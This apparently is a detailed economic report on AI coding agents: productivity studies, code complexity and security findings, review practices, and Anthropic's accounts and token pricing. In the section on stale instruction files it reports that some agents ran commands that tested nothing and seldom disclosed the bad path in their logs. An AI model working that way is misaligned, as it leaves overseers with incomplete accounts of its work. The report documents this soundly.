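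Demirer and colleagues conclude that consumers have gained little. They suggest that the extra apps may be poor or that people may have no more time to find and try new ones than before, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If time is the limit, total use won't rise, but people could still gain by switching to new apps that suit them better. In that case, more of the new apps should find at least a small audience, but the researchers found that fewer did. Their measure counts only new apps, so it would miss improvements to existing ones, and most professional developers probably spend more time on existing programs than on new ones.

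App stores also leave out software that firms sell to other firms or build for their own staff. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Counts of releases or downloads would not include this gain. But nobody has measured how much money those organisations saved or whether the tools they built work reliably, and purchased software took a growing share of American investment over the same period.

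Building a tool instead of buying one can also save a firm more than it saves society. If a firm cancels a $10,000 subscription and builds its own tool for $4,000, it is $6,000 better off. The vendor loses $10,000 in sales but may save only $1,000 in costs, because it has already written the program. Society has then spent $4,000 to save $1,000, which is a net loss unless the new tool is worth at least $3,000 more to the firm than the old one.

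### Two large rewrites

The largest reported gains come from individual projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

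If that team had been five people on $125,000 each, it would have cost between $625,000 and $1.25 million. Three and a half months of one engineer's pay comes to about $36,000, so with the AI bill the rewrite cost roughly $156,000 plus the time of the supporting team. That is a large saving if GitHub would otherwise have paid for the rewrite by hand. If not, the benefit is the new version's value to GitHub and its users, which could be much less than $625,000. Lower costs also lead to more rewrites, including some that are worth less than they would have cost by hand.

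Rewriting an existing program suits agents particularly well. Unlike most development, a rewrite starts with a finished program that shows what the new one should do, and an agent can run both and compare the results. In the 40-hour example, that removes much of the deciding and makes testing easier, so writing code becomes a larger share of the work and the possible gain is larger.

These projects also became known because they succeeded. If 1,000 teams tried agents on a big project, and their gains in output followed a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the best ten teams would all gain about 80% or more. If the average gain were zero, the best ten would still gain about 70% or more. Someone who read only about those ten could hardly tell whether the tools helped the typical team. The two rewrites show that agents can do work of this size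 at a known price, but estimating the average gain also requires data on projects that failed.

### The national economy

A large enough gain in developers' productivity should eventually appear in national output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. The increase is about 0.6% if it includes the extra spending that came with the rise in share prices. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

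GDP counts a new data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not the computing inside ever produces anything useful, so the 0.3% isn't a return on the tools. A productivity gain would mean more goods and services from each hour of work, which is the part Furman finds debatable.

Furman's finding rules out a large productivity boom so far, but it is weak evidence about programmers' productivity. If developers' work makes up, say, 1% of American GDP and AI raises its useful output by 30%, GDP would rise by 0.3%, or 0.1 percentage points a year over three years. That is too small to distinguish from the usual movements in national productivity. Even a doubling of developers' useful output would add only about a third of a percentage point a year over the same period. An increase large enough to stand out would have to come from the industries that use the extra software, and this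 evidence doesn't clearly show one yet.

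## Whether the code is good enough to be worth its cost

Counts of pull requests and releases leave out what the code costs afterwards. Someone has to review it and fix its defects, and security holes can let attackers in. Tangled code slows down later changes, and inefficient code needs more hardware and electricity for as long as the program runs. A faster way of writing code saves only what is left after these costs:

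**net saving = time saved in writing − extra review − extra repairs − extra upkeep − extra running costs**

People's code has all of these costs too, so only the difference counts.

### Warnings and complexity after projects adopt agents

The most direct evidence on upkeep comes from open-source projects. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied 518 GitHub projects, most of which received their first pull request from an agent in mid-2025. They measured the code with SonarQube, which examines code without running it. It warns about suspicious patterns and scores cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard the code is to follow. For example, a loop adds one point and a condition inside it adds two, because a reader has to keep both in mind.

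The researchers matched these projects with others of similar age, activity and programming language. They compared the 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool to 606 matched projects, and the 117 that already used AI code editors to 73 matched projects. The estimates cover the six months after adoption and adjust for the amount of code in each project.

| Change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | Project already used AI editors |
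|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues summarise the last two rows as rises of about 18% and 39%. The projects that already used AI editors got the extra complexity without a lasting gain in speed.

The evidence is weaker for that second group. Its complexity was already above the expected level two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the rise, and 73 projects make a small comparison group. The tools also date from 2025. Warnings and complexity are signs of future trouble rather than defects, and other evidence doesn't yet show that such trouble has followed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable change in the number of problems people reported after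 open-source projects adopted agents. The share of commits that fixed bugs rose by 3.6%, which wasn't statistically significant.

### Whether written instructions lower the cost

Many teams keep files in their projects with instructions for agents, such as which tests to run and which coding rules to follow. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) went back to the same projects and sorted them by whether they had such files in November 2025. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without the files and 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively, and commits by 38% and 28%.

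If the instruction files caused the difference, a few pages of text would halve the extra complexity at almost no cost. But the researchers present this as a hypothesis to test. Fewer than 4% of the projects with files had them before the month they adopted agents. Teams that write the files may also review code more carefully or use better models, and their projects were better known to begin with. On the other hand, if teams wrote the files because their code was getting worse, the comparison understates how much the files help.

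Instructions also go out of date. In a separate sample of companies' projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never changed 74% of the instruction files after adding them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that agents given outdated lines still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but some ran a command that tested nothing or searched a folder that no longer existed. Agents mentioned where the wrong path came from in only 2 of 133 runs, so a person reading the log would have had little chance of finding the bad line.

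### Review and running costs inside companies

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes at one technology company over the year to April 2026. Neither the paper nor LeadDev's article on the results, *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), names the company, but the paper lists Google as the researchers' employer. The company's software records which characters an AI tool wrote, so the researchers didn't have to guess. AI's share of new code rose from 29% to 69% during the year.

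The quality comparisons cover C++, which programmers often use for software that has to run fast. The table shows AI-written changes relative to human-written ones.

| Measure | AI-written relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review comments that block the change until someone resolves them | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Time until the change is merged | 1.19 |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 |
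| Reversals after merging | About 0.9 |

These figures don't adjust for size. The AI-written changes were much larger than the human-written ones, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33, and drew fewer blocking comments per line. The extra review is worthwhile if the extra lines do useful work, but it wastes reviewers' time if the model used more lines for the same job.

The AI-written code contained about twice as many loops and called standard libraries, which experts have already made fast, 30% to 40% less often. Over the year, processor use grew to 1.31 times its starting level in functions that AI mostly wrote and to 1.25 times in those that people mostly wrote, a difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to 1.36 and 1.25 times, a difference of about 8%. People may give AI different kinds of functions to write, so the tools may not have caused the whole gap. The data also mix old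 and new models.

A 5% increase in computing matters most for software that runs on many machines. A server that draws 500 W around the clock uses about 4,400 kWh a year, so 5% more computing adds about 220 kWh. Couch's agents, at 1.3 kWh a day, would use about 300 kWh over 230 working days. If a program fills ten such servers, the extra computing could use about seven times as much electricity in a year as the agents would use writing code. For a program that runs for a few minutes a day, the extra electricity is negligible.

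Tran and colleagues also had a model rewrite 50 functions, and found that telling it which kinds of inefficiency to avoid cut the relevant warnings by 11%. Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher at the University of Auckland, told LeadDev that she expects the quality of AI-written code to keep improving but thinks its fit with a company's existing design will probably remain a problem.

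Reviewers have partly coped with the larger volume by looking less closely. At the company where pull requests doubled, He and colleagues found that the share on which a person left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. A person still approved about half without any comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in review across 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Reviewing less closely saves effort now, but the team may later have to deal with defects that a closer reader would have caught.

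### Security flaws in older and newer models

In 2021 researchers found that about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested how much later models have improved. They had 32 models attempt each of 119 short programming tasks 100 times, and ran the code first through ordinary tests and then through an attack. The table shows the share of attempts that worked but were vulnerable to the attack. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

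| Company | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: about 30% | GPT-5: about 10% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: about 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 24% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 28% |

Google's models improved more than they appear to in the table. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working code in 69% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94%, so the insecure share of the working code fell from about 44% to 30%. An upgrade can still bring back an old weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code often let numbers grow too large for the space set aside for them, a mistake its predecessor had almost stopped making. Nearly every model, old or new, wrote code that let an attacker forge log entries.

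Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that more than 100 models passed 56% of security tests on average, and that this rate has stalled. The company's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives a pass rate of 68% for the best recent model, GPT-5.5, and 50% to 53% for six of the eleven new models. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits if customers worry about AI-written code. Its tasks also differ from those of Santos de Moura and colleagues. In addition, an average over many models can stay flat while the best ones improve.

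Tests of complete agents give much lower scores. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code around each one and asked agents to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Six agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25%.

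The result shows how often agents repeat the mistakes in the original code when nobody warns them. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of agents' code is insecure, because every task comes from a place where the original code was vulnerable. That code would score zero on the same test. In one task, a program had to read settings from a file that a user uploads. The agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, wrote code that passed all 14 ordinary tests but would have let an attacker use the uploaded file to make the program create objects of their choosing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reading function.

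Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the scores of three of the four retested models by 16 to 22 points. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46%. Wu and colleagues include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes one of the models tested, but that model ranked in the middle.

Existing code also affects the quality of what AI tools write. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), whose tests include the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found that agents wrote less secure code when the code around it was insecure, and that secure surrounding code helped them. A firm with old, poorly protected software may therefore get worse results from the same tool than one that starts afresh.

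Agents can't yet reliably repair the damage either. In *SecProbe* (2026), no agent completely fixed more than 30% of 353 security tasks, although many attempts partly succeeded, with average scores of 51 to 76 out of 100.

### Accepted changes, reversals and cheap checks

AI-written code in real projects looks better than these security tests suggest. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used an automatic scanner and found 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines in AI-written code and 13.6 in human-written code, with similar rates for the most serious alerts. Scanners miss many flaws, so the comparison is better evidence about common mistakes than about subtle ones.

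Maintainers also accept most of what agents submit. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines 9,428 pull requests that agents submitted to popular Python projects. Maintainers merged 77% of them. The rate ranged from 90% for Codex to 38% for Devin, perhaps partly because programmers use the tools for different jobs. The paper also compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely or less likely to introduce a bug, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

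Acceptance alone is weak evidence of quality when reviewers are reading less. Reversals are somewhat better evidence, and He and colleagues found that they didn't rise. But people reverse a change only if they notice a serious problem soon enough, so counting reversals misses slow programs, awkward designs and security holes that nobody has found.

Tran and colleagues found that AI-written changes failed more builds but led to fewer reversals, so automatic checks and reviewers probably caught many of the extra errors before release. A failed build mostly takes computer time and a few minutes of attention, whereas a fault that reaches customers can take days to trace.

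Reviews by another model are cheap too. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a review that reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 5,000 costs $1.00, so it pays for itself if it saves one minute of a developer's time at $62.50 an hour. In 44% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' test, at least one of the six models produced secure code, while the best single model did so in 25%. A second model may therefore notice flaws that the first one missed, although spotting a flaw in finished code is a different skill from avoiding it.

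### Whether complexity matters if machines do the upkeep

A high complexity score describes a difficulty for people, so it might not matter if agents make the later changes as well.

The evidence so far suggests that messy code hinders agents, but less than it hinders people. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents 33 tasks in pairs of projects, one with cleaner code than the other. Agents finished the tasks equally often in both versions, but used fewer resources in the cleaner one. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 agent-written pull requests and found that agents tended to use more tokens to review and repair code that scored worse on a quality measure designed for human readers. This may be because worse code arrives in larger pull requests, which use more tokens anyway.

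Suppose a 39% rise in code complexity increases an agent's token use by 39%. A developer whose agents use $17.50 of tokens a day would pay about $7 more. If the same rise made four hours of a person's work on existing code take 39% longer, the extra 1.6 hours or so would cost $98. Having agents maintain the code would avoid most of that cost, as long as they succeed.

When AI coding tools fail, a person has to take over code that nobody on the team has read. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accept working code before they can explain it and later ask an agent to find the bugs. About 54% of developers rated handing the upkeep back to AI as effective. Work can then continue without anyone understanding the program, so the team becomes more dependent on the tool and on whatever its supplier charges. This may be reasonable for a small internal program that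 the team could rebuild in a day, but it is much riskier for a payment system.

### How repairs use up a saving

Suppose that a change takes a developer six hours to write and test by hand, and an agent cuts that to three. Review, including the author's replies, takes one hour for the handwritten version. The table assumes that review time rises in proportion to the blocking comments in Tran and colleagues' study, and that the chance of a fault rises from 10% to 13%, in proportion to the failed builds. Each fault takes eight hours to repair. Both ratios are pessimistic, since the AI-written changes in that study were larger and automatic checks catch many failures early. The 10% slowdown in later work on the code is a guess.

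| Hours per change | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Review | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Repairing faults | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Later changes to the same code | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Tokens ($6, converted at $62.50 an hour) | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 13.8 | 12.6 |

The agent saves three hours at first, but only about 1.2 hours remain after the other costs. With everything else unchanged, nothing would be left if any one of these things happened:

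- Review took about 3.1 hours instead of 1.9.
- The chance of a fault reached about 27%.
- Later work on the code became 29% slower.

The last of these is the hardest to rule out. If a 39% rise in complexity slowed later work by 39%, using the agent would lose the team about 0.6 hours per change. If agents also did the later work and cut it from six hours to three, the slowdown would add 1.2 hours instead of 2.3, and the team would still save 0.6 hours. Nobody has measured how much a given rise in complexity slows people or agents down over several years.

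Rare, expensive faults can matter more than all the common ones. The remaining saving of 1.2 hours per change is worth about $72. If a break-in costs the firm $200,000, one extra break-in for every 2,800 changes would cancel that saving. No study of ordinary development is precise enough to detect a difference that small. A firm whose software handles money or medical records therefore has good reason to pay for a careful security review of each change, but a script that sorts one team's files doesn't need one.

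## Whether prices cover the cost of running the models

A developer who compares an agent's token bill with the hours it saves is counting the price of the tokens, which may be lower than the cost of supplying them. If investors pay the difference, buyers can gain from a tool that costs more to supply than its benefits are worth. Buyers also risk a price rise after they have arranged their work around the tool.

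The claim that AI companies sell at a loss can mean several things. A company can sell tokens for more than they cost to produce and still lose money once research spending is counted. It can also make a profit on its average token but lose heavily on a subscriber who uses a monthly plan to its limit.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, contains its first audited accounts. A week later it added unaudited third-quarter results. The table starts from the figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. Compute spending for the first two quarters is calculated from the nine-month total and the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending.

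| 2026, $ billion | January to March | April to June | July to September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 | $1.77 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the nine months, most of which has nothing to do with the price of tokens. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that $94.3 billion of it comes from loans and similar contracts that investors can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rose, those shares became worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

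Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, puts the company's revenue at about 40 cents per dollar spent on compute in early 2025. Later that year Zitron, in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, used inside sources to argue that generative AI had "ruinous costs". The accounts support him for that period, as Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A year later, its revenue exceeded its compute costs.

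### Whether a token sells for more than it costs to serve

The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's accounts don't give one, because their line for compute covers training and experiments as well as customers' requests. The company also didn't publish how many tokens it processed or what each one cost. Strauss and O'Reilly contrast this with oil and gas producers, which must report their output, average price and average cost per barrel.

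Two published margins differ widely, and the accounts can be used to check both. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that implies that serving customers cost $6.5 billion, but Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on compute of every kind. The estimate can be right only if Anthropic had more than $900 million of other direct costs for serving customers.

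Palazzolo gives a much higher margin of 85%. If that were the gross margin for the first half of the year, serving customers would have cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, and the other 73% would have gone to training and research. That is possible for a company racing to build new models, but the accounts neither confirm it nor rule it out, so 85% is a best case.

Even if all of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter had gone on customers' requests and none on training, the company would have had 42 cents left from each dollar of revenue. In the second quarter it would have had 52 cents. Some of that goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms handle more than 40% of its sales. Anthropic doesn't disclose their cut, but if they kept 20% of those sales and the company counted the cut among its other costs, about 33 cents would remain in the third quarter.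 The average token therefore sold for well above the cost of the computing behind it.

An average can hide losses on particular products. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders fund the gap. Developers who use the cheapest model may well be getting a subsidised one, even if those who pay Anthropic's list price aren't.

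Anthropic's compute bill can also be higher or lower than R, the value of the resources used. The bill includes the profits of chip makers and cloud companies, which are a transfer and not a resource. But some suppliers own shares in the AI companies, which gives them a reason to offer capacity at a discount. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic had not filed its contracts with its main suppliers, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

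### Whether sales also pay for research

In the third quarter Anthropic spent $17.5 billion, including research, and had revenue of $17.0 billion. About $2 billion of the spending was a charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares, which isn't a cost of making or running AI. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter.

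The company prefers an "adjusted" margin, which fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This measure also leaves out employees' pay in shares. That omission is harder to defend, because employees would want more cash if they got no shares.

Sceptics doubted that Anthropic was making any profit. *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, a May 2026 issue of Ed Zitron's newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, pointed to a deal with Elon Musk's company SpaceX for data-centre capacity. The full price was $1.25 billion a month, but Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June. Zitron couldn't tell how large the reduction was. If it exceeded $974 million, about 39% of two months' fees at full price, it accounted for the whole second-quarter profit.

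Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, wrote in September that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was "as crazy as they are". The company's filing a month later showed an operating profit for the second quarter under ordinary accounting rules, but it was the only one in seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The third quarter is better evidence than the second because the introductory fee had presumably ended by then. Anthropic lost money that quarter, as Zitron expected, but the loss was smaller than the donation charge.

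Mowshowitz argues instead that investors are unlikely to be paying for most of the service, because most of their money is still in the bank. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, so it has used up only about $10 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. However, cash figures can make a company's finances look better than they are if it has signed contracts for capacity it hasn't yet received, and Anthropic has signed many such contracts.

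#### Research as an investment

Defenders of AI companies often say that research spending is an investment, so a loss in a given year doesn't show that prices are too low. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model, which in a later year earns $3 billion after the cost of serving its users. If the company spends $4 billion on the successor that same year, it reports a loss of $1 billion, although the model has earned three times what it cost to develop.

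Zitron replies that the company can never stop paying for successors. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) supports this, reporting that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. A firm that stopped developing models to enjoy the profits on its current one would lose most of its sales within a year or so, unless its rivals stopped too. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-time investment, and the price of a coding tool should cover it in the long run. The example still shows why a growing company can lose money on products that pay for themselves. Each year's research spending supports the next year's sales, which in this industry have been several times larger.

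#### OpenAI

Less is known about OpenAI, and the figures are older. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and an investor.

This is weak evidence about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the accounts cover the whole company, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing. The accounts also cover a year in which Anthropic's finances were as bad. Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, reported an $8 billion loss that appears to be for 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. That is a loss of about $1.74 per dollar of sales. Anthropic had closed the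 gap by the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI may or may not have done the same.

### Whether flat subscriptions lose money on heavy users

In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by use and 21%, or $6.9 billion, came from subscriptions. Individuals can subscribe for $20, $100 or $200 a month. Sacra's profile shows that large firms already bear most of the risk of heavy use, because the self-service enterprise plan charges $20 a month per person and bills every token at list price.

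In SemiAnalysis's test, a $200 subscriber who used the plan to its limit could get $8,000 of tokens at list prices. The table uses two estimates of what each dollar of tokens costs to supply. The lower, 15 cents, follows from the 85% margin, and the higher, 58 cents, assigns all of Anthropic's third-quarter compute to customers. The higher estimate overstates the cost because it includes training and because many customers pay less than the list price.

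| Tokens used in a month, at list prices | Cost at 15 cents per dollar | Cost at 58 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $15 | $58 |
| $368 (Couch's $17.50 a day for 21 days) | $55 | $213 |
| $856 (average at the company He and colleagues studied) | $128 | $496 |
| $8,000 (the plan's limit) | $1,200 | $4,640 |

A subscriber at Couch's level on a $200 plan is somewhere between clearly profitable and slightly unprofitable for Anthropic. One who reaches the limit loses the company money whether a dollar of tokens costs 15 cents or 58 cents to serve. Covering that loss takes six subscribers who use only $100 of tokens a month at the lower cost, and 32 at the higher. Whether Anthropic's plans lose money overall depends on how many subscribers come near the limit, which the company doesn't publish.

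Subscribers may also account for a larger share of computing than of revenue. If they use, on average, three times as many tokens as their fees would buy at list price, they use about 44% of all tokens but provide 21% of revenue. Customers who pay by the token would then be covering part of a large subsidy to subscribers.

The cost of serving a heavy user also changes from month to month. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its aircraft in advance, because it contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead and pays whether or not it uses the capacity. When chips are idle, an extra task costs little more than the electricity, which is at most a few per cent of the token price. When they are all in use, the company has to turn customers away or buy more capacity at short notice, so the heaviest subscribers cost more to serve than they do on average. In the third quarter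 it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts.

### Companies that resell other companies' models

Cursor and GitHub Copilot sell tools that run largely on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They pay for those models by the token regardless of what they charge customers, so flat prices are riskier for them than for the model makers. A subscriber who uses $856 of tokens a month costs Anthropic between $128 and $496 in compute. The same subscriber costs a reseller $856, less any discount it can negotiate, because the reseller also pays the model maker's margin.

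Both companies moved towards billing by use in June 2025. Cursor replaced the fixed number of fast requests in its $20 plan with an allowance of model use, measured at the model makers' prices. The next month it apologised for how it handled the change and offered refunds for unexpected charges. GitHub began to enforce monthly limits on what it calls premium requests and to charge 4 cents for each one over the limit.

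Resellers depend on suppliers who also compete with them. In Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, Zitron accused Anthropic of setting prices to raise the costs of coding start-ups, which were among its most active customers, while selling its own coding agent. He suggested several motives, including a need to restrain customers who were pushing its capacity to the limit. A reseller can avoid this dependence by running its own model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets others download and adapt, so Cursor pays for the computing but not for another company's margin on each token.

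### Whether prices will rise

Zitron expects prices to rise once investors tire of paying. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the increase needed. If customers had bought the same amount, Anthropic could have covered all its third-quarter costs with prices 3% higher, and earned an operating margin of 20% with prices 29% higher. The 29% increase would cost a developer who uses $856 of tokens a month an extra $248 a month, or about $3,000 a year. That is 2.4% of a $125,000 salary, so a firm that gets even a 15% gain in useful output would still have reason to buy the tool. Subscribers near their limits would face a much bigger increase if companies ended flat plans.

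So far prices have fallen. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and its successor, Fable 5.2, costs a fifth less. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply.

Prices can fall without subsidies growing, because the cost of producing a token is falling too. If a token costs $1.50 to supply and sells for $1.00, and the cost halves every year, the $1.00 price covers it after about seven months. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given task falls at least tenfold a year, which suggests that costs could more than halve each year, although energy is only a small part of them. Revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even as the company spent more on training.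 It fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term capacity.

Anthropic's spending commitments could lead to price rises instead. It has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $447.5 billion of this is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, and the rest is due by 2045. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, less than the next year's commitments. Sales were still growing, and Sacra estimates that they had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. But Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to pay, so it needs further growth.

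Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to spend with it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts contracts worth $630 billion in the original filing, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that margins would come under heavy pressure if demand slowed, since most customers can leave at any time.

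Slower demand wouldn't necessarily raise prices. An airline with empty seats sells them cheaply, because any fare above the cost of carrying one more passenger helps to pay for the aircraft. An AI company with idle chips has the same reason to cut its prices, even if it then can't cover its average cost. Prices are more likely to rise if demand exceeds capacity, or if several sellers fail and the rest face less competition. A shortage of capacity would probably be temporary, because companies are building so many data centres.

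Investors can keep prices low for a long time. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That much money could cover operating losses like the third quarter's for decades, but it covers little more than two years of commitments at the average rate before 2031. The company's ability to keep prices low therefore depends much more on whether it can fill the capacity it has ordered.

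Future profits will also be harder to compare with past ones. Anthropic used to buy computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip maker Broadcom, and accountants treat these leases more like investments in equipment. Because of this change in accounting, a price may appear to cover costs one year but not the next, even if the chips and customers are the same.

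### Bills that overran their budgets

Some companies that pay by the token have already overspent their budgets. Uber used up its annual token budget in one quarter, about four times the planned rate. This can happen without extraordinary spending per person. A firm that budgeted $214 a month for each developer would run out in three months if its developers used tokens at the rate of the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2026, Axios described corporate America as entering its "AI sticker shock phase". Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions organisations that have already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost.

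Nobody knows beforehand how long an agent will work on a task, and the price of a long session grows faster than its length because the model re-reads the earlier context at each step. The table assumes that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, 300 of them written by the model, and omits the small surcharge for storing new text. It compares the cost of a session at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices with the cost if cached tokens were priced at a tenth of fresh input, as on most of Anthropic's older models.

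| Steps in the session | Cost at Fable 5.2's prices | Cost with cached tokens at a tenth of the input price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.13 | $1.86 |
| 100 | $2.75 | $5.72 |
| 200 | $7.50 | $19.44 |
| 400 | $23.00 | $70.88 |

A task that takes 400 steps costs about eight times as much as one that takes 100, and the developer may not be able to tell which kind of task it is. Bai and colleagues found that even the same task varies in cost from one run to the next. Anthropic's cut in the price of cached tokens considerably reduces the risk of an unexpectedly high cost, since long sessions benefit most from it.

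Random variation doesn't explain an overrun like Uber's, however. Suppose 100 developers each give an agent five tasks a day for 21 days, and the cost of a task averages $4 with a standard deviation of $4. The monthly bill would average $42,000 and rarely differ from that by more than about $800, because cheap tasks offset expensive ones. An overrun of several times the budget means that the average bill has risen. Developers may have given agents more tasks, let sessions run longer or switched to a stronger model. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $8 for Fable 5.2, with output prices in the same proportions. Switching from Sonnet 5.5 to Fable 5.2 would quadruple the bill for the same number of tokens.

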